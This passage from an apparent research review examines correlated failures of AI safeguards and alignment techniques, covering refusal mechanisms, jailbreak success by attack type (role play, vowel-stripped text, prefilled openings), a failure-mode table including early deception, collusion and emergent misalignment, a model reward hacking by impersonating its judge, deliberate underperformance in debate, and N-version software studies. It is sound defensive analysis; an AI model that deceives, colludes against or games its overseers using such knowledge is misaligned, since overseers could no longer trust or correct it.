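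The difference is small in some cases, though. Averaged over all amounts of training, attacks on the models trained on mathematics succeeded 8.5% of the time with supervised fine-tuning, 9.1% with DPO and 6.8% with ORPO. For the engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, the three methods were within the margin of error of one another. An auditor who tests models after only a little training could therefore treat methods as equivalent even though their effects would differ after more training.

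In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to answer harmful questions and then tried to restore their safety. ORPO was the most effective method at removing the safeguards, and the only one that worked on Gemma-2. DPO was the most effective at restoring them, but it also reduced the models' general ability.

The kinds of harmful question that the models answered depended mainly on the training data. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models on the same safety dataset with different methods, some methods restored more safety than others, but the models had similar strengths and weaknesses across categories of question. If two teams use different methods on the same safety data, an auditor should therefore expect their models to be weak in the same categories.

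### How similar is similar enough?

As with the psychological tests, the number of distinct methods depends on the threshold. In the later layers of Gemma-2, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO would count as one method if the threshold were a cosine similarity of 0.7, but as two if it were 0.9.

One way to choose a threshold is to check how much the measure varies when the method stays the same. Yu and colleagues searched the same trained model for circuits several times from independent starting points. The circuits they found overlapped by only 26% on average, although each could produce refusals without the others. A 26% overlap between circuits from two methods would therefore not be evidence that the methods differ. For refusal directions, Nguyen and colleagues found that the direction in a given model hardly changed with the choice of prompts. But they report only one trained model for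 each combination of method and base model, so it is unclear how much the direction would differ between two training runs of the same method.

Directions can also differ without much practical consequence. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate refusal directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, lower than the figure for supervised fine-tuning and ORPO in the later layers of Gemma-2.

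But when Joad and colleagues added any one of these directions to the activations, they got nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing directions revealed more of a difference, because models without the direction for safety refusals still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that called for refusal on other grounds. So even within one model, the number of refusal mechanisms a researcher finds depends on whether they add directions or remove them.

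Explanations of how a training method works also change as research continues. An early study concluded that DPO reduces toxic language by quieting a few groups of weights in the MLP blocks, but *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found this explanation incomplete. A list that groups training methods by mechanism should therefore give the date of each explanation.

### Internal similarity and shared failures

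The results of Nguyen and colleagues give little reason to expect models with similar refusal directions to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO had the most similar refusal directions, but their attack success rates were the furthest apart in five of the six comparisons. For Llama on StrongREJECT, for example, the rates were 34.3% with supervised fine-tuning, 1.2% with ORPO and 6.7% with reasoning-based training.

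The paper doesn't report the verdict on each prompt, so every attack that beat ORPO may also have beaten supervised fine-tuning. It breaks down the StrongREJECT results by type of attack, with 60 prompts for each. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama and Gemma-2 were weakest against prompts that used role play or demanded a cheerful, helpful answer. Qwen3 resisted those better but was vulnerable to encoded text, such as requests with the vowels removed. Even after ORPO, 11 of the 60 requests without vowels succeeded, out of 16 successful attacks on that model in total. Over 70% of such requests had succeeded before any safety training, so the weakness was already in the base model. Changing the training method reduced it but didn't remove it.

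Some weaknesses may come from what the training methods have in common. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback all give the strongest training signal to the first few words of an answer. An attacker who can write those words for the model, such as "Sure, here is how", skips the part of the answer that training changed most.

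In their test on a Llama chat model, such attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when they penalised words that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained one did. This supports their diagnosis for that model. However, they didn't train separate copies with each method, so the claim that all the methods share the weakness rests on their argument about the training signal.

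Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar internals either. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that had seen different data at the end of their initial training. One version's final data concerned safety, and after the same supervised fine-tuning, none of the other five refused significantly more or less than it did. After they all then went through the same DPO, the safety version refused significantly more than four of the other five. Testing refusals only after supervised fine-tuning would have made the six versions look equivalent, even though they responded differently to further training.

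Comparing two models' internals is therefore more useful for choosing which attacks to run on them than for deciding whether to count their training methods as the same.

### Beyond small models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the DPO check by Ponkshe and colleagues used a much smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues tested only one size from each model family. They note that earlier studies of whether circuits stay the same as models grow had mixed results and only covered models up to about 2.8 billion parameters.

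They also left out mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only some of their components, because patching a layer wouldn't show which of its components had caused the effect. They tested no methods that generate new training examples as the model learns, and no combination of preference training with reasoning. Their results are therefore little evidence about a large model whose developer used several of these methods in sequence.

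*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared behaviour at a larger scale, between models trained to refuse and models trained to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. One pair of models used a set-up like that of OpenAI's o4-mini and was meant to differ only in the safety training. The other pair was two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many ways. The patterns were generally similar in both pairs. A developer with a matched pair like the first could also record which harmful prompts each model fails on, and so measure how far their failures overlap without having to understand either mechanism.

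## Which conditions would defeat several alignment techniques at once?

Two techniques can change a model in different ways and still fail for the same reason. An auditor can therefore ask what conditions make each technique fail, without examining the model's internals. Dung and Mai did this for seven alignment techniques, which are methods of training or designing an AI system to do what its developers intend. They focused on catastrophes that highly capable systems might cause and left out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance.

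Dung and Mai distinguish general failure modes, which can threaten techniques that work in very different ways, from specific ones, which threaten only a narrow family. For example, a technique that makes AI systems debate each other fails if it is as easy to argue convincingly for a falsehood as for the truth, but this doesn't affect techniques that don't use debate. They analysed only general failure modes because only those could defeat many techniques together.

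### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

The techniques are:

- Human feedback, the most common form of safety training, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- AI feedback replaces some or all of the human raters with an AI system that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will learn the intended behaviour without the supervisor's mistakes.
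- Debate trains AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question and rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can solve. A new model learns from the combined result, and the process repeats with the new model.

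The general failure modes are:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, including any loss of performance.
- Capability growth: AI systems become extremely capable, or their abilities jump suddenly.
- Early deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
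- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

The table gives Dung and Mai's judgements, which are the same in the 2025 preprint and the 2026 published version. "Yes" means the condition could defeat the technique.

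| Failure mode | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tax | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| Capability growth | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Early deception | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Collusion | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
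| Emergent misalignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Hard evaluation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Dangerous generalisation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Number of "yes" entries | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Human feedback has no safety tax problem because companies want it anyway to make models more helpful and less likely to insult customers. Collusion isn't a problem either, since no second AI system takes part and no small group of raters has much influence. But raters can't reward an answer correctly if they can't tell whether it's true, so the technique breaks down once models are far more capable than their raters.

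With AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, one generation of AI can supervise the next. A sudden jump in ability could leave the supervisor too far behind the model it supervises, and the two might also collude.

Early deception is the only condition that Dung and Mai clearly say would not defeat debate. They cite formal results in which honest strategies win, so a debate could expose a deceptive system. They doubt that people could judge debates between systems far beyond human ability, just as gorillas couldn't judge a debate between people. They are also unsure whether debate would cost too much, because it takes several rounds and needs human judges, though AI judges might make it affordable.

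Representation engineering takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to evaluate answers. However, a model that is already deceptive might evade it, and using it to train against deception might only teach the model to deceive better.

Scientist AI would avoid early deception because a system without goals has no reason to deceive. It also has no alignment training that could generalise badly. However, it would probably carry a safety tax, because it would be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification is expensive because a person has to split up every task.

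### Which techniques fail together

The overlap score used for circuits (shared items divided by distinct ones) also works for failure modes. If only "yes" entries are counted, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes, so their overlap is 6/6. Human feedback and debate each have an overlap of 5/6 with both of those techniques. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, so their overlap is 1/6.

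Dung and Mai conclude that the three cheapest training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) would tend to fail together because they rely on the same pipeline. In that pipeline, a developer trains a model first on a huge amount of text, then on example answers and finally on feedback. All three also assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

Adding more techniques doesn't necessarily help. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI, so it could defeat the other six even if a developer combined them.

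They therefore recommend giving priority to techniques that fail in different situations from the existing ones, often even over techniques that fail less. Suppose a developer's current technique fails in 10 of 100 situations. One new technique fails in only 5, but all of them are among those 10, so the combination fails in 5. Another fails in 30, but only 2 of them are among the 10, so the combination fails in 2. The second new technique is the better addition, even though it fails six times as often as the first.

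By this reasoning, Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering. They also find Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising, and suggest that publicly funded projects might accept a trade-off that competing companies would not.

Some of these techniques are hard to combine with current ones, though. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas current models acquire most of their abilities before alignment training. Scientist AI would need a new architecture and training method. Dung and Mai suggest keeping such techniques in reserve in case, for example, models trained in the usual way begin to resist shutdown.

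### How much the overlap depends on the list

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table conflict with their text. They write that capability growth is a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks it as unclear. They also write that iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, while the table marks it as prone to neither. In their discussion, they write that representation engineering is not prone to dangerous generalisation, which contradicts both the table and their detailed analysis.

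Splitting or merging failure modes also changes the overlap. "Capability growth" covers both very high ability and sudden jumps. Dung and Mai link the failure of human feedback to very high ability and the failure of AI feedback to sudden jumps. If these were separate failure modes, the two techniques would share four of seven instead of five of six.

Merging two failure modes can have the opposite effect. Early deception and collusion could both count as a model working against its overseers. Debate and representation engineering would then share two failure modes of five instead of one of six. A good argument for this merger is that a model that pretends to be aligned is presumably also more willing to collude. If so, early deception could defeat representation engineering while collusion defeats debate. The two techniques would then fail together for closely related reasons, which are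 in different rows of the original table.

The next table shows how such choices affect the scores.

| Change | Pair of techniques | Original overlap | New overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split capability growth into high ability and sudden jumps | human feedback and AI feedback | 5/6 | 4/7 |
| Merge early deception and collusion | debate and representation engineering | 1/6 | 2/5 |
| Follow the text on iterated amplification | iterated amplification and AI feedback | 1/7 | 3/7 |
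| Count every "unclear" as "yes" | debate and Scientist AI | 0/6 | 3/6 |

Leaving out failure modes that affect only one technique also raises the overlap score. If AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation each had three failure modes of their own, their overlap would fall from 6/6 to 6/12. But the same six conditions would still threaten both, so a developer using the two together would be no safer. The list of shared conditions is therefore more informative than the score.

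The scores also don't account for how likely each condition is. If dangerous generalisation were far more likely than the other six conditions combined, debate and representation engineering would often face the same threat despite their low overlap. A "yes" means only that a technique has a real chance of failing, so two techniques with a "yes" in the same row won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. Measuring how often they fail together requires testing them on the same cases, as in the experiment on seven safeguards described in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*.

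Emergent misalignment shows how much a "yes" can leave open. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it when a model they had trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose initial training data differed in what it taught them about AI. All four became misaligned after training on each of three harmful datasets. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early avoided it in most cases.

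However, low rates of misbehavior in ordinary tests may be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* reports that common remedies, such as further training on harmless data, can leave a model that behaves well on simple questions but misbehaves again when the questions contain cues from the harmful training.

### Evidence on the most important entries

If the uncertain cost of debate is ignored, debate differs from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation only in the entry for early deception. If early deception could defeat debate, all three would have the same six failure modes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this entry in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They argue that debate training limits how often a model gives misaligned answers only if the model doesn't deliberately underperform during training. A deceptive model might avoid using a strong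 counterargument so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for ruling this out but say that nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

The "no" for representation engineering on emergent misalignment is also doubtful. Dung and Mai reason that the misalignment is linked to recognisable features in a model's activations, which a developer could suppress. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own "misalignment direction" lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing one taken from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Representation engineering can reduce emergent misalignment, but a developer who doesn't know which training data caused the problem could make it worse.

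If both of these entries changed to "yes", debate and representation engineering would share three of the six failure modes. The pair, which Dung and Mai recommend combining, would then be much less complementary than it appears in their table.

Other evidence makes debate look more distinct from AI feedback. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. With AI feedback alone, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic.

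In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked each answer before the judge ruled. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for AI feedback, and no longer collapsed as training continued. Exploiting the judge is not among Dung and Mai's seven failure modes. Adding it as a failure mode that threatens AI feedback but not debate would lower the overlap between the two from 5/6 to 5/7.

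But that entry would depend on whether the design limits how much the critic can write. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms. A word limit fixed this, but they expect critics to exploit the judge by default without some such restriction. An AI judge can replace the human one, but training with debate took more steps than with AI feedback. They did not test whether debate reduces deception.

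*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal argument that training a Scientist AI is unlikely to produce a predictor that deliberately causes harm. The argument assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among all the possible ones, and that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. If both assumptions hold, the argument supports Scientist AI's "no" for early deception. It doesn't settle the "unclear" for capability growth, because one of Dung and Mai's worries there is that people might misuse a very capable system, and the argument doesn't cover misuse. It also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, or an agent that someone builds around the predictor.

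### Can a system beat techniques it doesn't know about?

The failure modes so far have been conditions that are either present or absent, but a capable misaligned system might actively look for ways past its protections. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that a strong enough attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, no amount of consumer antivirus software will stop a government's hackers. In such cases, OscarD would rather have one very secure layer, but adds that weak layers can still be very useful if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

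Supporters of stacking many imperfect techniques reply that a misaligned system would have to beat all of them without knowing which ones its developers use. Trying to find out might set off an alarm. Limits on the system's abilities would also make the other protections harder to beat.

This reply assumes that developers can keep their techniques secret from the system. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) points out that training data already contains much of what a model would need to deceive its overseers, including how training works and what overseers look for. The essay proposes leaving out alignment forums and machine-learning papers. This would remove about 80% of the material, according to the essay's estimate, though a superintelligent system might work out the rest.

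Models without this knowledge would also be less useful for alignment research. The essay suggests adding the knowledge later, only to models that have passed safety checks, while still withholding details such as the exact tests. The secrecy would then depend partly on those checks, which a deceptive model might pass.

Even perfect secrecy would help only against deliberate evasion, which includes early deception, collusion and perhaps some cases of dangerous generalisation. It wouldn't help with hard evaluation, because a rater who can't recognise a false answer may reward it even if the model isn't trying to fool anyone. Training can also reveal a technique's weaknesses to the model. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model learned from its rewards which tricks worked on the judge. Secrecy is therefore more realistic for a monitor kept out of training than for techniques that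 train the model.

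## Why do safeguards built independently still fail on the same cases?

Running two safeguards on the same harmful cases gives three numbers: the share that the first misses (p₁), the share that the second misses (p₂) and the share that both miss. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* uses an exact formula that connects them:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second term corrects that product using φ, the correlation between the two safeguards' failures. To calculate φ, an auditor gives each safeguard a column, records a 1 for each case it misses and a 0 for each case it catches, then takes the ordinary correlation between the two columns.

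For the earlier pair of filters that each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts, φ is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if they are identical, and −0.11 if they don't overlap, which is the lowest value possible with these miss rates. At φ = 0.5, 55 prompts get past both filters. The second filter still helps, since it stops 45 of the 100 prompts the first misses, but an independent filter would stop 90.

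The formula assumes that both safeguards receive the same input. If the first rewrites the prompt before the second receives it, testing each on the original prompt may not show how they behave in sequence.

φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, because otherwise the weaker safeguard must miss some cases that the stronger one catches. If p₁ is the lower rate, the ceiling is √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))). Recall filter A, which misses 50 of 1,000 prompts, and filter B, which misses the same 50 and 100 others. Adding B to A is useless, yet φ is only 0.55. That looks like a moderate correlation, but it is the highest possible for miss rates of 5% and 15%. An auditor who reports φ should therefore report its ceiling too.

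Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* explains that common-cause failures are several failures with one shared cause. Reliability engineers measure them with the beta factor, β, which is the probability that when one component fails, it does so from a cause that disables the others too. Suppose two pumps each fail on 1% of demands and β is 10%. A shared cause then stops both pumps on 0.1% of demands, and separate faults coincide on about 0.008%. The total is roughly eleven times the 0.01% found by multiplying the two pumps' failure rates.

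In this example φ is also about 0.10, since the two measures nearly agree when failures are rare and equally common in both components. But φ only describes how often failures coincide, while β attributes the coincidences to a shared cause, such as a flood or a maintenance error. Failures can also coincide without any such event.

### Hard cases

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by duplicating them. A spare pump helps if the first one wears out, but a second copy of a program has the same bugs as the first. So in N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, separate teams write their own versions from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

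Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions built by separate teams can still tend to fail on the same cases. Let θ(x) be the chance that an independently built version fails on case x, or the share of versions that would fail on x if thousands of teams each wrote one. Two versions written by teams with no contact both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so their failures on any one known case are independent.

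Over many cases, the joint failure rate is the average of θ², written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

joint failure = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The squared average is again what multiplication gives. The variance is zero if all cases are equally hard. If some are harder than others, the variance is positive, and two independently built versions will on average fail together more often than you would expect from multiplication.

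Suppose each safeguard fails with probability θ, where θ is 0.02 on the easy half of cases and 0.38 on the hard half. Each safeguard's average failure rate is 0.20, so multiplying the two averages gives a joint failure rate of 0.04. The true joint rate is the average of 0.02² and 0.38², which is 0.0724. The difference, 0.0324, is the variance of θ, and the correlation between the two safeguards' failures, φ, is 0.20.

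Two versions' failures can be independent on each case and still be correlated overall, because one version's failure is evidence that the case is hard. If one version has failed, there is a 95% chance that the case is hard. The second version's chance of failing therefore rises from 20% to about 36%, although neither version affects the other.

The gap widens as we add more versions to the stack. The next table continues the example with the number of cases, out of a million, on which all the versions fail.

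| Versions | Predicted by multiplication | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 72,400 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 27,440 |
| 5 | 320 | 3,962 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 31 |

The error can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every version handles 99% of demands correctly and the remaining 1% are difficult. A single version fails on 0.58% of demands. Multiplying the two versions' failure rates gives 0.0034% for a pair, but the pair actually fails on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

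Safeguards can still fail together even when each case defeats only a small share of them. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs in which no input defeats more than a tenth of the versions, and a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among 5 versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17 versions to get below that rate.

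### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

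Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

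Programs written on different campuses also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those and 613 others. If the two programs failed independently, we would expect less than one joint failure. The correlation between their failures (φ) is 0.59, the highest possible for two programs with these failure rates.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one possible arrangement. In a questionnaire, the students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory, though it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as similar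 training in geometry.

Redundancy still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

The result angered supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to develop the method, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. They said the programs were small and poorly tested, and that a more disciplined study at UCLA had found different results. In that study, six teams wrote flight control software, and the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

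Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. In their own programs, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the code. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. The UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

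The evidence supports Knight and Leveson on independence. Researchers in a later NASA experiment, including one of their critics, reached the same conclusion using 20 programs from four universities. The critics were right that all these programs were small student projects, but so were the programs in the UCLA study. This limitation leaves it unclear how large the effect would be elsewhere, but Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for the problem they tested.

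Auditors of AI safeguards could easily make the same mistake of assuming that two safeguards fail together only if they share a fault. Two guard models may miss the same prompt for different reasons, perhaps because one can't read the language and the other cuts off long messages before the harmful part. Auditors looking for a common flaw would find none, even though the prompt gets past both models.

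### Can different methods do better than independence?

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams draw on the same population of possible programs, so that each case is equally hard for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If the teams use two different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and the formula becomes:

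joint failure = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the earlier example, suppose that a version built by method B fails on 38% of the cases that are easy for A and on 2% of those that are hard for A. Each version still fails on 20% of cases overall, but both fail on only 0.76%, compared with 4% under independence and 7.24% for two versions built by the same method.

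Deliberately giving teams different methods is called forced diversity. The teams might use different programming languages or ways of testing, or have staff with different expertise. Airbus used forced diversity in the flight control software of the A320. Boeing decided against separate software versions for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers. Those conversations help catch errors in the requirements, which would otherwise affect every version.

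Forced diversity may not achieve a negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. The correlation was negative in data from another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

Forced diversity can help without going that far. Suppose methods A and B are equally reliable, and a pair of safeguards built with A alone would be as reliable as a pair built with B alone. Then a pair with one safeguard from each method is at least as reliable as either of those pairs, and more reliable unless exactly the same cases are hard for both methods.

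But a method can be too weak to be worth adding, however different it is. Suppose method A fails on 1% of one half of the cases and 5% of the other, while method B fails on 50% of the first half and 10% of the second. If failures are independent within each half, A and B fail together on 0.5% of all cases, less than the 0.9% expected if their failures were independent overall. Two independently built versions of A would fail together on only 0.13%. A developer who chose the pair with the lowest failure correlation (φ) would therefore get nearly four times as many joint failures.

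*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It combined 23 language models, run through five coding tools, with three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent.

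Switching languages or tools often did not change which inputs a program failed on. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once, which gives 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs φ was 1, meaning that the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of these 121 pairs combined programs from different tools. The most common mistake was in a test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

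Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the approach. But the average overstates what diversity achieved, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs could outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. The experiment also had only one program from each combination of model, tool and language, so it can't show how much of the variation comes from chance.

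### Correlation without a shared mechanism

A high φ alone isn't enough for an auditor to list two safeguards as one mitigation by the mechanism criterion. In the example with easy and hard cases, φ was 0.20 even though the two versions shared no component and neither influenced the other. Two AI safeguards could show the same correlation because some harmful requests are vague, heavily disguised or written in a rare language, and so defeat most safeguards, whatever their design.

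φ also depends on which cases the auditor chooses. If the test in the example had included only hard cases, each version would have missed 38% of them and φ would have been zero, because there would be no variation in difficulty. Mixing in easy cases raises φ to 0.20 without any change to either version. Two studies can therefore report different correlations for the same pair of safeguards, and both can be right.

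To look for causes of shared failures other than difficulty, one can group cases by how many *other* safeguards miss them and calculate φ within each group. In the example, the correlation would disappear within each group. With real safeguards some usually remains, but *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* warns against treating it as proof of a shared mechanism. A crude measure of difficulty puts cases of unequal difficulty in the same group, so difficulty still causes some correlation there. The paper's own estimate of the share due to difficulty changes a good deal with the measure used.

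The line between difficulty and a shared cause can be unclear. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a case's difficulty, θ, depends on how people develop the versions. Suppose ten companies train their guard models on the same public dataset, which contains no Swahili. Harmful requests in Swahili are hard for all ten, which counts as difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Someone who knew about the dataset would call it a common cause and could fix it by adding Swahili examples. An auditor who attributes joint failures to hard cases should therefore say which safeguards the cases are hard for.

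An engineer who only wants to know how much harm gets through can measure joint failures directly, without determining their cause. Strict targets require many tests. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000 requires about 46,000 consecutive tests without a failure. For the far stricter targets of life-critical software, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at all.

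The tests also have to resemble the cases the system will receive. An attacker who can recognise the hard cases will send only those. In the example, joint failures would then rise from 7.24% to 14.44%, even though φ would fall to zero.

The cause of a shared failure matters to a designer choosing the next safeguard. If two guard models fail together because they share a faulty component, such as a program that garbles certain characters before either model reads them, repairing it may fix both. If they fail together because certain requests are hard for guard models in general, those requests will probably be hard for a third guard model from another company too. The designer would do better to add a safeguard that can handle those requests easily, such as a fixed rule that limits what an agent can do however the request is worded.

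## Do safeguards miss the same inputs?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, by Chenglin Yang, tested how often fixed rules and LLM judges miss the same dangerous actions when they check an agent's work in advance.

The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands, database queries and cloud operations. Of these, 560 were labeled as dangerous actions to block, 180 as calling for a warning, and 379 as harmless. The actions came from three sets. The first had 300 actions, which the rules' developers had used to tune the rules. The second had 630, which the same project wrote later. The third had 189, mostly about cloud services, which the rules were not designed to cover. The test included no adaptive attacks.

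The stack had five layers. One was a set of 174 written rules that each searched an action's text for a pattern. The other four were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every layer could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or refer it to a human.

Yang scored referrals in two ways because the study had no data on what human reviewers would do with them. Lenient scoring counts a referral as a catch, and strict scoring counts it as a miss. Both count a warning on a dangerous action as a miss, since the action still runs.

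### How many layers a stack is worth

Under lenient scoring, Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their failures were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both models, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, so if their failures were independent of Opus's, 1.4% would have got past both the rules and Opus, close to the actual 1.3%.

To compare such results, Yang defines a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", n. It is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real stack does:

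n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If two layers fail independently, their joint miss rate is g², so n is 2.

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and n is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and n is ln(0.013)/ln(0.119), or about 2.

The lowest possible n isn't always 1. A stack can't miss more than its best layer does, so n has a floor:

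floor = ln(lowest miss rate in the stack) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 if all the layers have the same miss rate, and it rises as their miss rates move apart. For example, Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. The floor for the blocklist and Opus is about 1.87, so the pair would seem to be worth almost two layers even if the blocklist caught nothing that Opus missed. Therefore, n is informative only when compared with its floor.

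The table gives results under strict scoring.

| Stack | Dangerous actions that got through, of 560 | n | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
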